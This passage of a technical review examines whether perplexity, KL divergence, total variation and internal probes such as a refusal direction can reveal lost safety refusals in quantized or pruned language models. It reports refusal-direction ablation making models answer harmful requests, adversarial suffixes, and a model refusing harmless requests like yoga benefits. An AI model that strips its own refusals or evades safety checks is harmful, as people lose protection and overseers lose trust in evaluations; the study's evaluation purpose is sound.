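| Reliability measure | Rank correlation with retained performance |
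|---|---|
| Ethics | 0.90 |
| Robustness to altered inputs | 0.86 |
| Truthfulness | 0.73 |
| Fairness | 0.36 |
| Privacy | 0.33 |
| Safety | −0.04 |

Accuracy may be a reasonable proxy for truthfulness and moral judgment, because both take knowledge and reasoning, and a model that loses those abilities should do worse. Refusing a harmful request takes much less of either. A Llama copy with half its weights pruned kept only 40% of the original's reasoning score but 101% of its safety score. The GPTQ copy kept 99.9% of the knowledge score but 84% of the safety score.

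The safety measure combines how well a model resists jailbreaks, refuses misuse and avoids needless refusals, so changes in one can offset changes in another. Even if the 17 copies of two models were independent, the confidence interval for the safety correlation would run from about −0.5 to 0.45. The lack of a visible relationship is a good reason not to rely on accuracy as a proxy, but the true correlation could still differ from zero.

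Developers often retrain pruned models to recover lost abilities, and this can also make quality a poor guide to refusal. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) reports that removing layers cut refusal of unsafe prompts from 66–97%, depending on the model family, to 29–51%. The original Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. Retraining its pruned copy on a mixture that included safety examples reproduced this behaviour. After retraining on a mixture without them, the pruned copy refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones.

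### Bias that appears question by question

Rath and Maliakkal tested whether perplexity reveals new stereotyping. They used 12,148 questions from BBQ, a bias benchmark, in which the context does not give the answer. For example, a question might mention an older and a younger person and ask which is forgetful. The correct answer is always that nobody can tell. Three models answered every question five times at each of five precision levels, from 16 bits to 3, giving 911,100 answers.

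The authors selected the questions on which the 16-bit model never gave the stereotyped answer in five attempts. They then counted how many drew that answer at least once after compression:

| Model | 4 bits: rise in perplexity | 4 bits: newly biased questions | 3 bits: rise in perplexity | 3 bits: newly biased questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.0% | 2.2% | 27.5% | 6.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.8% | 5.6% | 10.2% | 17.7% |
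| Phi-3.5-mini | 10.5% | 3.4% | 83.3% | 21.1% |

The paper's abstract reports that perplexity rose by less than 3% at 4 bits for all three models, but its results include rises of up to 10.5%. Within each model, perplexity and new bias both increased as precision fell from 6 bits to 3. Perplexity was a poor guide to differences in new bias between models. At 3 bits, Mistral's perplexity rose by less than half as much as Qwen's, yet Mistral had about three times Qwen's rate of newly biased questions. The 3-bit Mistral copy would have met a perplexity limit chosen for Qwen.

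The selected questions started with no stereotyped answers, so their bias could only go up, and random variation could account for some of the increase. It probably does not account for much, because at most 0.9% of the questions became biased at 8 bits. The overall share of stereotyped answers also rose, from 17.5% at 16 bits to 24.2% at 3 bits, so improvements on other questions did not fully offset the new bias.

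In other cases, changes in individual responses do cancel out in the aggregate score. Hua and colleagues tested 50 quantized copies of ten models on 13 bias datasets. On one dataset of conversations, 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased in cases where the aggregate score did not change significantly. Responses the model was uncertain about were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. A developer who replaced perplexity with an average bias score could still miss large changes for particular questions or groups.

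### Larger models

Refusal may be more robust in some larger models. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) tested versions of a 27-billion-weight Qwen model compressed to between about 5.2 and 1.1 bits per weight. All of them refused about 98% of harmful requests. Their scores on a knowledge test held steady until the smallest version, which scored 87.7%, against 95.2% for the original. A developer who saw the steady scores and inferred that refusals were intact would have been right.

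The same developer would have learned nothing about stereotypes in open-ended answers, which an independent judge found in 24% to 27% of the compressed versions' replies. That share stayed roughly level as compression increased, so it is better evidence of a problem that standard tests miss than of damage caused by compression. Results from one model also cannot establish that larger models keep their refusals when compressed. In the cache study, Qwen2.5-72B lost 1.2% of its refusals with a 3-bit cache but 98.4% with a 2-bit one.

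### What very high perplexity can tell a developer

A very large rise in perplexity does signal damage. In the cache study, all 14 combinations with at least nine times the 16-bit perplexity had flip rates of 50% or more on AdvBench, although other runs of one of them gave 42% and 46%. A classifier mistaking gibberish for compliance doesn't fully explain these rates, because annotators in the human check counted garbled replies as refusals and their labels still gave a flip rate of 90.5% for Qwen2.5-7B at 4 bits.

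A rule that rejected every combination with more than five times the 16-bit perplexity would have made no false rejections among the 44. But it would have missed six of the 20 combinations with flip rates above 10%. In four of those six, new refusals roughly offset or outnumbered the lost ones. The other two were the 3-bit caches for Yi-1.5-9B and Phi-3.5-mini, where refusal rates fell by 17 and 41 percentage points.

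The rule would also save little money. A model with nine times its original perplexity is usually too poor at ordinary tasks to release, so a developer would discard it without a safety test. The cutoff also might not suit quantized weights. In Rath and Maliakkal's study, perplexity rose by at most 83%, far below fivefold, but the model with that rise gave stereotyped answers to a fifth of the questions that the original had never answered that way. Developers can use perplexity to discard broken models before paying for safety tests, but the models that pass still need those tests.

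## Distance from the original model as a proxy

Quality scores can miss lost refusals because they measure a different ability. Distance measures compare the compressed model's outputs with the reference model's, whatever those outputs are. If the reference model was safe and the compressed model behaves almost identically, the compressed model should be safe too, and a developer can conclude this without knowing how refusal works. A near-perfect copy also keeps the reference model's faults, so if the reference model answers a fifth of harmful requests, the copy will answer about a fifth of them too.

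If the distance were zero on every possible input, alignment would certainly have survived compression. In practice it is above zero, and developers usually measure it on a sample of harmless text. They need to know how much behaviour can change at a given distance, and whether the distance on harmless text helps predict how the compressed model responds to harmful requests.

### KL divergence, total variation and flips

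Let p(v) be the probability that the reference model gives to token v as the next token, and q(v) the probability that the compressed model gives it. Then, at one position in a text:

KL divergence = sum over v of p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v))

total variation = ½ × sum over v of |p(v) − q(v)|

token flip = 1 if the two models have different most probable tokens, otherwise 0

Developers average each measure over many positions. With natural logarithms, the unit of KL divergence is the nat. Suppose that a reply can begin only with "Sorry" or "Sure":

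| | Reference model (Sorry, Sure) | Compressed model (Sorry, Sure) | KL divergence | Total variation | Token flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow lead | 60%, 40% | 45%, 55% | 0.045 | 0.15 | Yes |
| Wide lead | 95%, 5% | 80%, 20% | 0.094 | 0.15 | No |

In both rows, 15 percentage points move from "Sorry" to "Sure", so the total variation is the same. KL divergence is twice as large in the row where the model still opens with a refusal, because the same change adds more to KL divergence when the probability is small.

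*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) uses one minus the total variation as a measure of fidelity. When two models sample tokens from these probabilities, this is the highest rate at which they could pick the same token if their random draws were coordinated. It is 85% in both rows.

Flips can also refer to whole answers. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for benchmark answers that change from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, after compression. Across the paper's six quantization schemes, accuracy changed by at most about 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Gains and losses roughly cancelled because a model tends to prefer its wrong answers by a smaller margin, so they change more often. In a 4-bit copy of Llama-2-70B, 5.0% of right answers and 13.2% of wrong ones changed.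 KL divergence and flips ranked the compressed models almost identically on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (rank correlation 0.981). The refusal flip rate is narrower because it counts only lost refusals.

### How many tokens a given distance changes

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) is the most thorough study of these measures. It covers 802 copies of 19 models, altered in nine ways that include quantization, pruning and random noise. Each copy and its reference model predicted every token from the same preceding text. The share of positions where the most probable token changed was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05 and a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. A total variation of 0.04 therefore means that the most probable token changes at about 4% of positions.

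KL divergence is harder to interpret. A small error changes the gap between the top two tokens in proportion to its size, but KL grows with the square of the error. The flip rate therefore grows roughly as the square root of KL, so a copy with a quarter of the KL has about half the flips. The ratio of the flip rate to the square root of KL also varies between models and texts, from 0.13 to 0.57. At a KL of 0.01 nats, whose square root is 0.1, from 1.3% to 5.7% of tokens could have flipped.

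Most of this variation comes from averaging. Suppose the KL is 0.01 at every token of one text, while in another it is 0.04 at a quarter of the tokens and zero elsewhere. The average KL is 0.01 in both, but the average square root is 0.1 in the first text and 0.05 in the second, so the second would have about half as many flips. Solutions to maths problems resemble the second text, because the model is nearly certain of most tokens and the divergence is concentrated in a few. Wikipedia articles are closer to the first.

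This matters to anyone who compares KL figures from different reports. Felicio looked at pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10%, and counted how often the copy with more flips had the lower distance:

| Pairs compared | Misordered by KL | Misordered by total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

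The result for total variation has held up fairly well on new data. On computer code, which the main study had left out, the ratio was between 0.98 and 1.05 for eight models and 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo, a model new to the study. Felicio treated the 54 combinations of model and text, rather than the 802 copies, as the independent cases.

The number of changed tokens is a poor guide to how the changes affect accuracy. Felicio compared two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B that had the same KL divergence from the original on maths problems and nearly the same flip rate. One lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8.

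### Why KL stops ranking good copies

Hundreds of people and companies publish compressed copies of popular models, and buyers often choose among them by KL. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, tested this practice on copies of two models. They measured KL on Wikipedia text and compared it with an average score over tests of coding, maths, following instructions and using software tools. A useful proxy would have a strongly negative rank correlation, since copies further from the original should do worse:

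| | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Devstral-Small-2-24B |
|---|---|---|
| All copies | −0.72 (28 copies) | −0.86 (41 copies) |
| Copies near the original | 0.00 (17 copies) | −0.24 (16 copies) |

As with perplexity, the strong correlations come mainly from badly damaged copies, many of them compressed to 2 or 3 bits. Among the other copies, the one with lower KL divergence was not reliably the better one.

The correlations near the original are somewhat suspect because Nikolić and colleagues chose each KL cutoff partly so that the correlation below it would not be significant. They got similar figures, −0.07 and −0.23, using only copies that kept at least 99% of the original's score, though this also narrows the range. With 17 copies, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of zero runs from about −0.5 to 0.5. Noise in the benchmarks could also hide a real relationship. Helcig and colleagues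 note that even an uncompressed model's score varies by about 1% from run to run when it samples its answers. Across seven models, they found that accuracy near the original falls roughly in proportion to KL. Both findings can be true if accuracy does fall with KL, but by too little to rank individual copies.

Changing the measurement did not help. Nikolić and colleagues tried 14 versions, including the most extreme KL values, longer passages, and the share of tokens on which the two models agreed. They also measured KL on replies to individual coding problems. When exactly one of two copies solved a problem, it was the copy with the lower KL only 42% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

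KL may still be useful for approving a checkpoint even if it cannot rank good copies. If every copy below some KL value kept the original model's refusals, a developer could approve any of them without knowing which was best. Nikolić and colleagues did not test refusals, so we cannot tell from their results whether such a cutoff exists.

### Volume and direction

Nikolić and colleagues explain the weak ranking by splitting disagreement into two parts. The volume, V, is the number of prompts on which one model succeeds and the other fails. The direction, f, is the share of those prompts on which the compressed model is the one that succeeds. On a test of N prompts:

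compressed model's score = reference model's score + V × (2f − 1) / N

Among copies near the original, KL's rank correlation with the volume of changes was 0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral. Its correlations with the direction of changes, for better or worse, were −0.14 and −0.41, and neither differed clearly from zero. Among badly damaged copies, the changes are mostly for the worse, so KL predicts the score as well as their volume.

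The same arithmetic works for refusals. Suppose a reference model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and the compressed model responds differently on 12. If the compressed model loses nine refusals and gains three, f is 3/12 and it refuses 90 + 12 × (0.5 − 1) = 84. If it loses three and gains nine, it refuses 96. The volume is 12 in both cases, but the refusal flip rate is 10% in the first and 3.3% in the second.

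Tests on harmful prompts also show changes in opposite directions offsetting each other. In Kaya's test with forced compliant openings, 4-bit quantization changed whether the reply was judged harmful on about 18% of prompts for both Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. For Qwen, 68 replies became harmful and 33 became harmless. For Llama, equal numbers changed in each direction. Xu and colleagues found that a 3-bit cache raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on HarmBench, a set of 320 harmful requests, from 65.3% to 76.6%. The rate rose even though the model answered 12% of the requests it had previously refused, because it gained about 61 refusals and lost about 25.

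Similar compression can also make some models refuse fewer harmful requests and others refuse more. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports that four of eight models refused significantly fewer at 4 bits and none refused significantly more. At 8 bits, the only significant change was in SmolLM2-1.7B, whose refusal rate rose by 10.2 points.

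The volume of changes limits how many refusals can be lost. In the example, the compressed model must still refuse at least 78 requests, because differing on 12 prompts can remove at most 12 refusals. A developer willing to lose five refusals per hundred prompts could approve any copy that differs on four or fewer, whichever way those responses changed. But the developer would need to know the volume on harmful prompts, and KL on Wikipedia text is at best a guide to the volume on ordinary tasks.

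### Errors in computing KL

Standard software can also get small KL values wrong, which is a problem for developers comparing very good copies. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, tested the KL function in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, on six quantized copies of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. The function was least reliable for the two 8-bit copies, which were closest to the original. It understated their average KL by 19.0% and 4.4%, and gave mathematically impossible negative values for 30.2% and 12.3% of tokens. With one common setting, it returned an average of exactly zero.

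The cause is cancellation. If two tokens' probabilities move from 0.500 each to 0.501 and 0.499, the terms in the KL sum are about −0.000999 and +0.001001, which almost cancel and leave 0.000002. A 16-bit number holds only about three significant digits, so rounding errors in the probabilities can be larger than the result. This matters less when the models are further apart.

The corrected function still overstated the two averages by 16.5% and 4.4%, because its input probabilities already contained rounding errors. Yang and colleagues recommend computing KL directly from logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. Their version matched a high-precision calculation on every token. An error of 19% in a tiny distance will rarely change whether a copy passes a loose cutoff, but it can reverse the order of two nearly identical copies. A developer who sees a reported distance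 of zero might also conclude that the copy needs no testing.

### When a small distance limits harm

A small total variation over complete replies would be a strong guarantee. If it were 0.01 for a given prompt, the chance of a harmful reply, or any other outcome, could differ by at most one percentage point between the original and compressed models, because sorting replies into harmful and harmless cannot increase the total variation. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) proves the equivalent result for the related Jensen–Shannon divergence when tokens are sorted into answers.

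Developers measure the difference at single tokens, however, and over a reply of 200 tokens the total variation can be as large as the sum of the 200 values. To guarantee that the risk of harm rises by no more than one percentage point, the average per token would have to be at most 0.01 / 200 = 0.00005. Helcig and colleagues call a copy "distribution-lossless" if the average is at most 0.01, which is 200 times that limit, and meeting even this looser standard takes 5 to 6 bits per weight.

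The guarantee is conservative, because most changes of wording do not make a reply harmful. Kaya's 8-bit copies reproduced only 7% to 35% of the original replies token for token, yet most replies kept their harm label. Requiring identical text would reject nearly every compressed model, including many safe ones. Any practical cutoff must therefore be based on evidence of how distance relates to harm in real models.

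A less demanding guarantee is available for the opening token. Felicio proves that the most probable token can change only if the total variation at that position is at least half the token's lead over the runner-up in the reference model. In the earlier table, "Sorry" leads by 90 points in the second row, so a flip would need a total variation of at least 0.45. In the first row it leads by 20 points, so a flip would need at least 0.10. Ferrara argues that refusals of openly harmful requests survive compression because they have wide leads, while less firmly trained behaviour changes first. Disguised requests probably have narrower leads, so they would be more important to check.

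A wide lead for the original's top answer makes a flip unlikely but doesn't rule it out. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) examined flips in the model Clef-flash. Questions on which the original gave its top answer a probability below 0.7 made up 16.3% of the test but 86% of the flips under one 4-bit format. That format still flipped 11 of the 18,125 questions on which the original was at least 90% confident. So few flips would hardly affect an accuracy score, but losing that many refusals of very dangerous requests could matter a great deal.

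An average distance can hide large changes at a few positions. An average total variation of 0.01 might mean a tiny shift everywhere, or a complete change in the model's predictions at one position in a hundred. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, found that quantization error is much larger on some passages of web text than on others, and that different methods tend to have large errors on the same passages (an average correlation of 0.82 over 50 pairs of methods). Their result covers only ordinary text, but if the same is true of harmful prompts, a developer could find the vulnerable ones once and use them to check many compressed models.

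KL averaged over a whole reply can also miss a large change in the first few tokens. *Steering Externalities* (2026) measured KL token by token after activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activations while it runs. On replies to harmful prompts, KL peaked in the first few tokens, which determine whether the model refuses. Suppose compression had the same effect, with a KL of 0.4 at each of the first five tokens of a 200-token reply and 0.001 at each of the rest. The average would be only 0.011, even though the model might have stopped refusing.

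### The missing test on harmful prompts

Felicio tested distance against token choices, and Nikolić and colleagues tested it against task scores. No published study appears to have measured KL or total variation on harmful prompts and compared it with refusal flips across compressed models. Without that comparison, nobody can calculate a trial-level R² or a surrogate threshold effect for distance as a proxy for refusal.

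*DataShield* (2026) comes close to testing this proxy, but it studies fine-tuning rather than compression. It measured KL divergence from the original model on a set of harmful prompts and found little divergence in models whose safety had suffered little. This is encouraging, but it does not show how often a model with low KL divergence has still lost refusals.

Kaya's experiments are the nearest evidence on compression. They compared refusal behaviour with a measure related to KL, the drop in the log probability that a copy gives to the original's replies to harmless prompts. Of the formats tested on all three models, a 4-bit format called MXFP4 moved furthest from the original in each. Yet it did not measurably change how often Qwen2.5-3B continued a harmful reply. Three formats that stayed closer to the original raised that rate by 4 to 8 points. A cutoff on this distance could therefore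 have rejected the MXFP4 copy while approving three copies that had become more harmful.

Kaya also built an artificial copy of Llama-3.2-3B with half the rounding error of the real 4-bit copy. The log-probability loss fell to about an eighth, from 0.038 to 0.005 nats per token, but the change in compliance with jailbreaks fell only from 10.3 points to 5.8. The square-root relation explains why this can happen, since KL and similar measures shrink much faster than the changes in behaviour as the error shrinks. A seemingly negligible KL may therefore accompany a non-negligible shift in refusals. In this case the model had become more cautious, but the developer could not have learned that from a distance measure alone.

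The missing study would be fairly cheap to run. For each of several hundred harmful prompts, researchers would record the original and compressed models' probabilities over the first few tokens of the reply. They would then compare the distance between those probabilities with the refusals the compressed model loses in full replies. They would need to test many separate models and report results separately for compressed copies close to the original. Total variation would be a better distance measure than KL divergence because its scale is easier to compare across models and prompts.

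A developer who has run the harmful prompts can also count refusals directly with little extra work. The probabilities would still show a refusal weakening before the model stops refusing, as when the probability of "Sorry" falls from 95% to 80%. But the developer should then record whether the probability rose or fell, which KL and total variation both discard.

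## Measurements inside the model as proxies

Directly measuring the mechanism that produces refusals could show whether compression has weakened or strengthened it, before the model generates any text. There is also a causal argument for this proxy that doesn't apply to perplexity. If compression can remove refusals only by damaging that mechanism, then a compressed model will keep its refusals as long as the mechanism is intact.

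### How to find a refusal direction

At each layer, a model represents a token as a list of several thousand numbers, its activation. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 13 open chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the activations at the tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply, then calculated

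r = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

Each combination of layer and token position gives one candidate for r. The selected candidate worked best on 64 further prompts. Removing it had to stop refusals and adding it had to cause them, with little other change to the model.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, with averages of (5, 2) on harmful prompts and (1, −1) on harmless ones. Then r is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.8, 0.6). A prompt with the activation (3, 1) has a projection of 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3.0 along this direction. Subtracting 3.0 × (0.8, 0.6) leaves (0.6, −0.8), whose projection is zero.

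When Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every layer, the models answered harmful requests they had previously refused. Qwen-7B gave harmful replies to 79.2% of HarmBench requests, up from 7.0%. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma-7B declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

No one had comparable evidence about extra heartbeats before CAST. In the additive model of that trial, these experiments measure b, the effect of the surrogate on the outcome, but not c, the effect of the treatment by all other routes. There are signs that other routes exist. With the refusal direction removed, Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies to 79.9% of HarmBench requests when it had no system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), but to 22.6% with its default one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large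 Language Models* (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differed, and that some components of refusal remained after ablation.

Recognising harm is also distinct from refusing. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Zhao and colleagues, who found separate directions for whether a request is harmful and whether to refuse it. A jailbroken model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

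### What compression does to the direction

The usual way to compare two directions is cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated it for compressed copies of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The similarity to the original direction was at least 0.99 after quantization by either of two methods, but between 0.34 and 0.90 after pruning half the weights. They concluded that this difference explains why quantized models are safer than pruned ones.

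However, they reported attack success rates only for the originals and the pruned copies, so their study contains no evidence on whether the quantized copies kept their refusals. Among the pruned copies, the cosine was a poor guide to the damage:

| Pruned copy | Cosine similarity | Attack success, plain requests (original, copy) | Attack success, with adversarial suffix (original, copy) |
|---|---|---|---|
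| Llama-2, smallest weights removed | 0.34 | 16%, 60% | 9%, 35% |
| Llama-2, Wanda with refusals | 0.35 | 16%, 17% | 9%, 13% |
| Llama-2, Wanda with ordinary text | 0.54 | 16%, 17% | 9%, 24% |
| Llama-3, Wanda with refusals | 0.73 | 1%, 1% | 1%, 4% |
| Llama-3, Wanda with ordinary text | 0.90 | 1%, 4% | 1%, 13% |

Wanda is a pruning method that uses sample text to decide which weights matter. An adversarial suffix is a string that an attacker appends to a request to prevent a refusal. The first two copies have almost the same cosine, but plain requests succeeded more than three times as often against one as against the other. For Llama-3, the copy with the higher cosine lost more safety.

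The low cosines may also exaggerate how far pruning moved the direction. The selection procedure ran again on each copy, and for most of the pruned copies it picked a different token position or layer than for the original. Directions from different positions or layers can differ even within one uncompressed model. Only the pruned copy with a cosine of 0.90 had its best candidate at the same position and layer as the original.

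Chhabra and Khalili also tried a repair that added a small multiple of the original direction back into one layer's weights. For the worst copy in the table, this cut the success rate of plain requests from 60% to about 48%, still three times the original's rate. One would expect this improvement if the direction is on the causal path. The remaining damage may have had another cause, or the repair may have been too weak.

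Kadadekar measured the direction and the refusals in quantized models. He ran four internal probes on six 16-bit models and the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies made from them. The cosine stayed above 0.97 in every copy, even those whose refusal rates had fallen by more than 60 points. A developer who approved copies with a cosine above 0.97 would have approved all 11, including seven hidden-danger checkpoints.

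The software problem that affects this study could be part of the explanation. If a change in the chat format caused some of the lost refusals, the weights and the direction could both be nearly intact. A cosine that a research program calculated from the weights would then not reveal the failure for a different reason, because the fault would lie in how the serving software used the model.

### How little 17 checkpoints can exclude

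Kadadekar found no significant difference in cosine between hidden-danger copies and the others (p = 0.606), but the test compared seven hidden-danger copies with at most four other quantized copies. Two of those four, both made from Qwen2.5-1.5B, had lost safety along with quality. The other two, made from Qwen2.5-7B, were the only copies not rejected on safety grounds. Even a probe that perfectly separated those two from the other nine would reach a p-value of only 0.036.

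The correlation between the cosine and a score for changes in the wording of refusals was −0.14. The paper reports 17 checkpoints, but its p-value of 0.673 fits 11. With 11 checkpoints, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.7 to 0.5, so small differences in the cosine, such as 0.98 versus 0.99, might still carry some information. The study is strong evidence against treating a high cosine as proof of safety, since a few clear counterexamples are enough to rule that out, but it is weak evidence against any other use of the refusal direction.

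### How a direction can survive when refusals do not

The cosine leaves out how far a prompt's activation lies along the direction. Suppose the later layers produce a refusal whenever the projection is above 6. These invented figures show two ways in which compression could remove most refusals and leave the cosine at exactly 1:

| | Average projection, harmful prompts | Average projection, harmless prompts | Length of r | Typical harmful prompt |
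|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10 | 2 | 8 | Refused |
| All projections halved | 5 | 1 | 4 | Answered |
| All projections lowered by 5 | 5 | −3 | 8 | Answered |

Measuring the length of r as well as its direction would show the halving but not the uniform fall, because subtracting one average from the other cancels any shift they share.

Damage to later layers could have the same effect. If compression changed those layers so that they produced a refusal only for readings above 11, the model would answer the typical harmful prompt even though nothing had changed at the layer where the developer took the reading. To catch this, the developer would have to estimate the compressed model's threshold, which requires observing some refusals.

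Averages also hide the prompts most at risk. Xu and colleagues model the effect of rounding as random noise added to each prompt's margin, the distance between its projection and the threshold:

chance of losing the refusal = Φ(−m / σ)

Here m is the margin, σ is the size of the noise along the direction, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a margin of 4, the chance is 2.3% if σ is 2 and 15.9% if σ is 4. With a margin of 1, it is 30.9% if σ is 2. If most prompts have similar margins, the model will lose most of its vulnerable refusals at about the same bit width. This is the paper's explanation for why Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% of its refusals with a 3-bit cache but 91.8% with a 2-bit one.

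However, the formula cannot produce a flip rate above 50%, because noise that is equally likely to push in either direction removes a refusal at most half the time. A 91.8% loss requires a systematic push toward compliance. This fits Kaya's finding that real rounding error shifted behaviour, while random error of the same size had almost no average effect. A useful proxy would therefore have to measure both the size and the sign of the shift along the refusal direction.

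A researcher could test the projection for unit-level surrogacy by checking whether the reference and compressed models are equally likely to refuse prompts with equal projections. The evidence from compressed models so far concerns the cosine, which can be tested only at the trial level. The cosine barely changed across trials while the change in refusals varied widely, so there is little variation in the cosine from which to estimate a surrogate threshold effect. Kadadekar suggests studying the magnitude of the direction in later work.

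### Entropy, calibration and safety-associated neurons

Kadadekar's second probe was the entropy of the first token, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible first tokens. It did not separate hidden-danger copies from the others either (p = 0.606). This is unsurprising because a model that opens with "Sorry" 95% of the time and "Sure" 5% of the time has the same entropy as one with those figures reversed. The third probe, calibration drift, summarised changes in the model's confidence. It has a similar weakness, because a model can be as confident in complying as it was in refusing. None of its versions came close to separating the groups (p ≥ 0.788).

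The last probe examined safety-associated neurons, which Kadadekar defined as the 5% of neurons in each layer whose activations differed most between harmful and harmless prompts in the 16-bit model. These neurons had a 1.39-fold excess of rounding error, which is very unlikely to be chance. But the excess was about the same in hidden-danger copies as in the rest (p = 0.979), so developers can't use it to decide which copies to approve. It may partly reflect how he chose the neurons, since those with large differences probably also have large activations, and larger values tend to have larger rounding errors.

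### Reading danger recognition before the reply

*Silent Alarm* proposes a protocol that tests whether a compressed model still recognises danger. It uses J-space, a set of internal representations that a model can put into words. For each layer, the protocol estimates how a small change in the activation affects the final layer, averaged over 100 ordinary texts. It then multiplies an activation by this estimate and converts the result into scores for the vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those the model has most readily available at that point.

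The authors take the top 100 words at each layer, at the last token before the reply begins. They count how many are on a fixed list of 170 words about refusal, risk and illegality, and add up the counts over all layers. They do this for 313 harmful requests and 320 harmless ones that contain alarming words. Their main measure, SafetyAUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request has a higher count than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model processes each prompt only once, and no judge is involved.

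The measure detects a model with badly damaged safety. Five of the six models tested scored between 0.895 and 0.979 at 16 bits. The sixth, a copy of Qwen3-4B with its refusal direction removed, scored 0.593 and gave harmful answers to 90.4% of the harmful requests.

It was less informative about quantization. At 8 bits, no score changed by more than about 0.01. The results at 4 bits were:

| Model | Change in SafetyAUC | Harmful answers, 16 bits | Harmful answers, 4 bits |
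|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.000 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −0.041 | 20.4% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.004 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, refusal direction removed | +0.086 | 90.4% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, extra safety training | +0.003 | 34.5% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.006 | 6.7% | 5.4% |

The model whose recognition fell most became slightly less harmful. A second measure, which also counts words suggesting willingness to comply, fell for all three ordinary Qwen models, but none of them gave more harmful answers. *Silent Alarm* treats such falls as early warnings of fragility that the behavioural test had not yet exposed. They may be, but no failure has confirmed this so far.

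The study could not have validated any proxy, because quantization hardly changed the outcome. The largest change in harmful answers at either precision was 2.9 points, and the first Prentice criterion requires an effect on the outcome. This also left almost nothing for a trial-level relationship to predict. Applying the protocol to Kadadekar's hidden-danger checkpoints would be a much better test, because some of those models had lost most of their refusals.

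The protocol would also miss some failures by design. If recognising harm and refusing are separate steps, compression could damage refusal without changing SafetyAUC. At 16 bits, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B have nearly the same score (0.979 and 0.975), but Qwen gave about three times as many harmful answers as Gemma. Under the protocol, a passing score is permission to move on to behavioural tests and explicitly not a certificate of safety.

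The one model whose recognition clearly improved had been edited to remove its refusal direction, and its case resembles that of R1-1776. *Silent Alarm* suggests that 4-bit rounding partly erased this precise edit to the weights. If so, the model would give fewer harmful answers after rounding. Harmful answers did fall by 2.9 points, but that is too small a change to confirm the explanation.

### Why a few large channels can erase refusals

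Xu and colleagues offer a more detailed account of how rounding the key-value cache destroys refusals. Each of the numbers in a key or value vector is a channel, and a channel's range is the gap between its largest and smallest values across tokens. A few outlier channels have far larger ranges than the rest. When a whole layer shares one rounding step, the outliers set it, just as the largest weight does for a group of weights:

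step = R / (2^b − 1)

where R is the largest range and b the number of bits. Suppose R is 70 and the cache has 3 bits, so the step is 70/7 = 10. If a channel that matters for refusal varies only between 0 and 4, every value in it rounds to 0, and the model can no longer use that channel to tell a harmful request from a harmless one. Giving the channel its own step of 4/7, or 0.57, would keep each value accurate to within 0.29.

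Separate steps do not help if refusal depends on the outlier channels themselves. Those channels already have about the finest step that the bit width allows. The authors prove that separate steps reduce the squared rounding error in the refusal channels by a fraction equal to

1 − average of (channel's range / R)²

For a range of 4 out of 70 this is 99.7%, but for a range of 63 out of 70 it is only 19%.

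Experiments on single layers support the first half of this account. When Xu and colleagues rounded all the channels in one layer of DeepSeek-7B to 3 bits with a shared step, 33.3% of refusals flipped. Leaving the largest 5% of channels unrounded cut this to 2.1%. In Qwen2.5-7B, the large channels themselves seem to matter for refusal, since rounding only the largest 5% flipped 31.2% of refusals, while rounding a random 5% flipped only 6.2%.

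The account is less complete for models like Qwen. If refusal channels already have the finest available step, that explains why separate steps would bring little benefit, but not why Qwen collapses at 6 bits when other models survive at 3. The paper's claim that refusal features are 100 to 1,000 times as vulnerable to rounding noise as the whole representation assumes that these features carry a hundredth to a thousandth of the average signal energy, which the derivation does not measure.

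### The per-channel reduction score

To find out which case applies, Xu and colleagues first round one layer at a time, using at least 50 prompts, to find the layer where rounding flips the most refusals. At that layer they compare two kinds of rounding, by default on 20 prompts:

per-channel reduction = 1 − (flip rate with a step for each channel / flip rate with one shared step)

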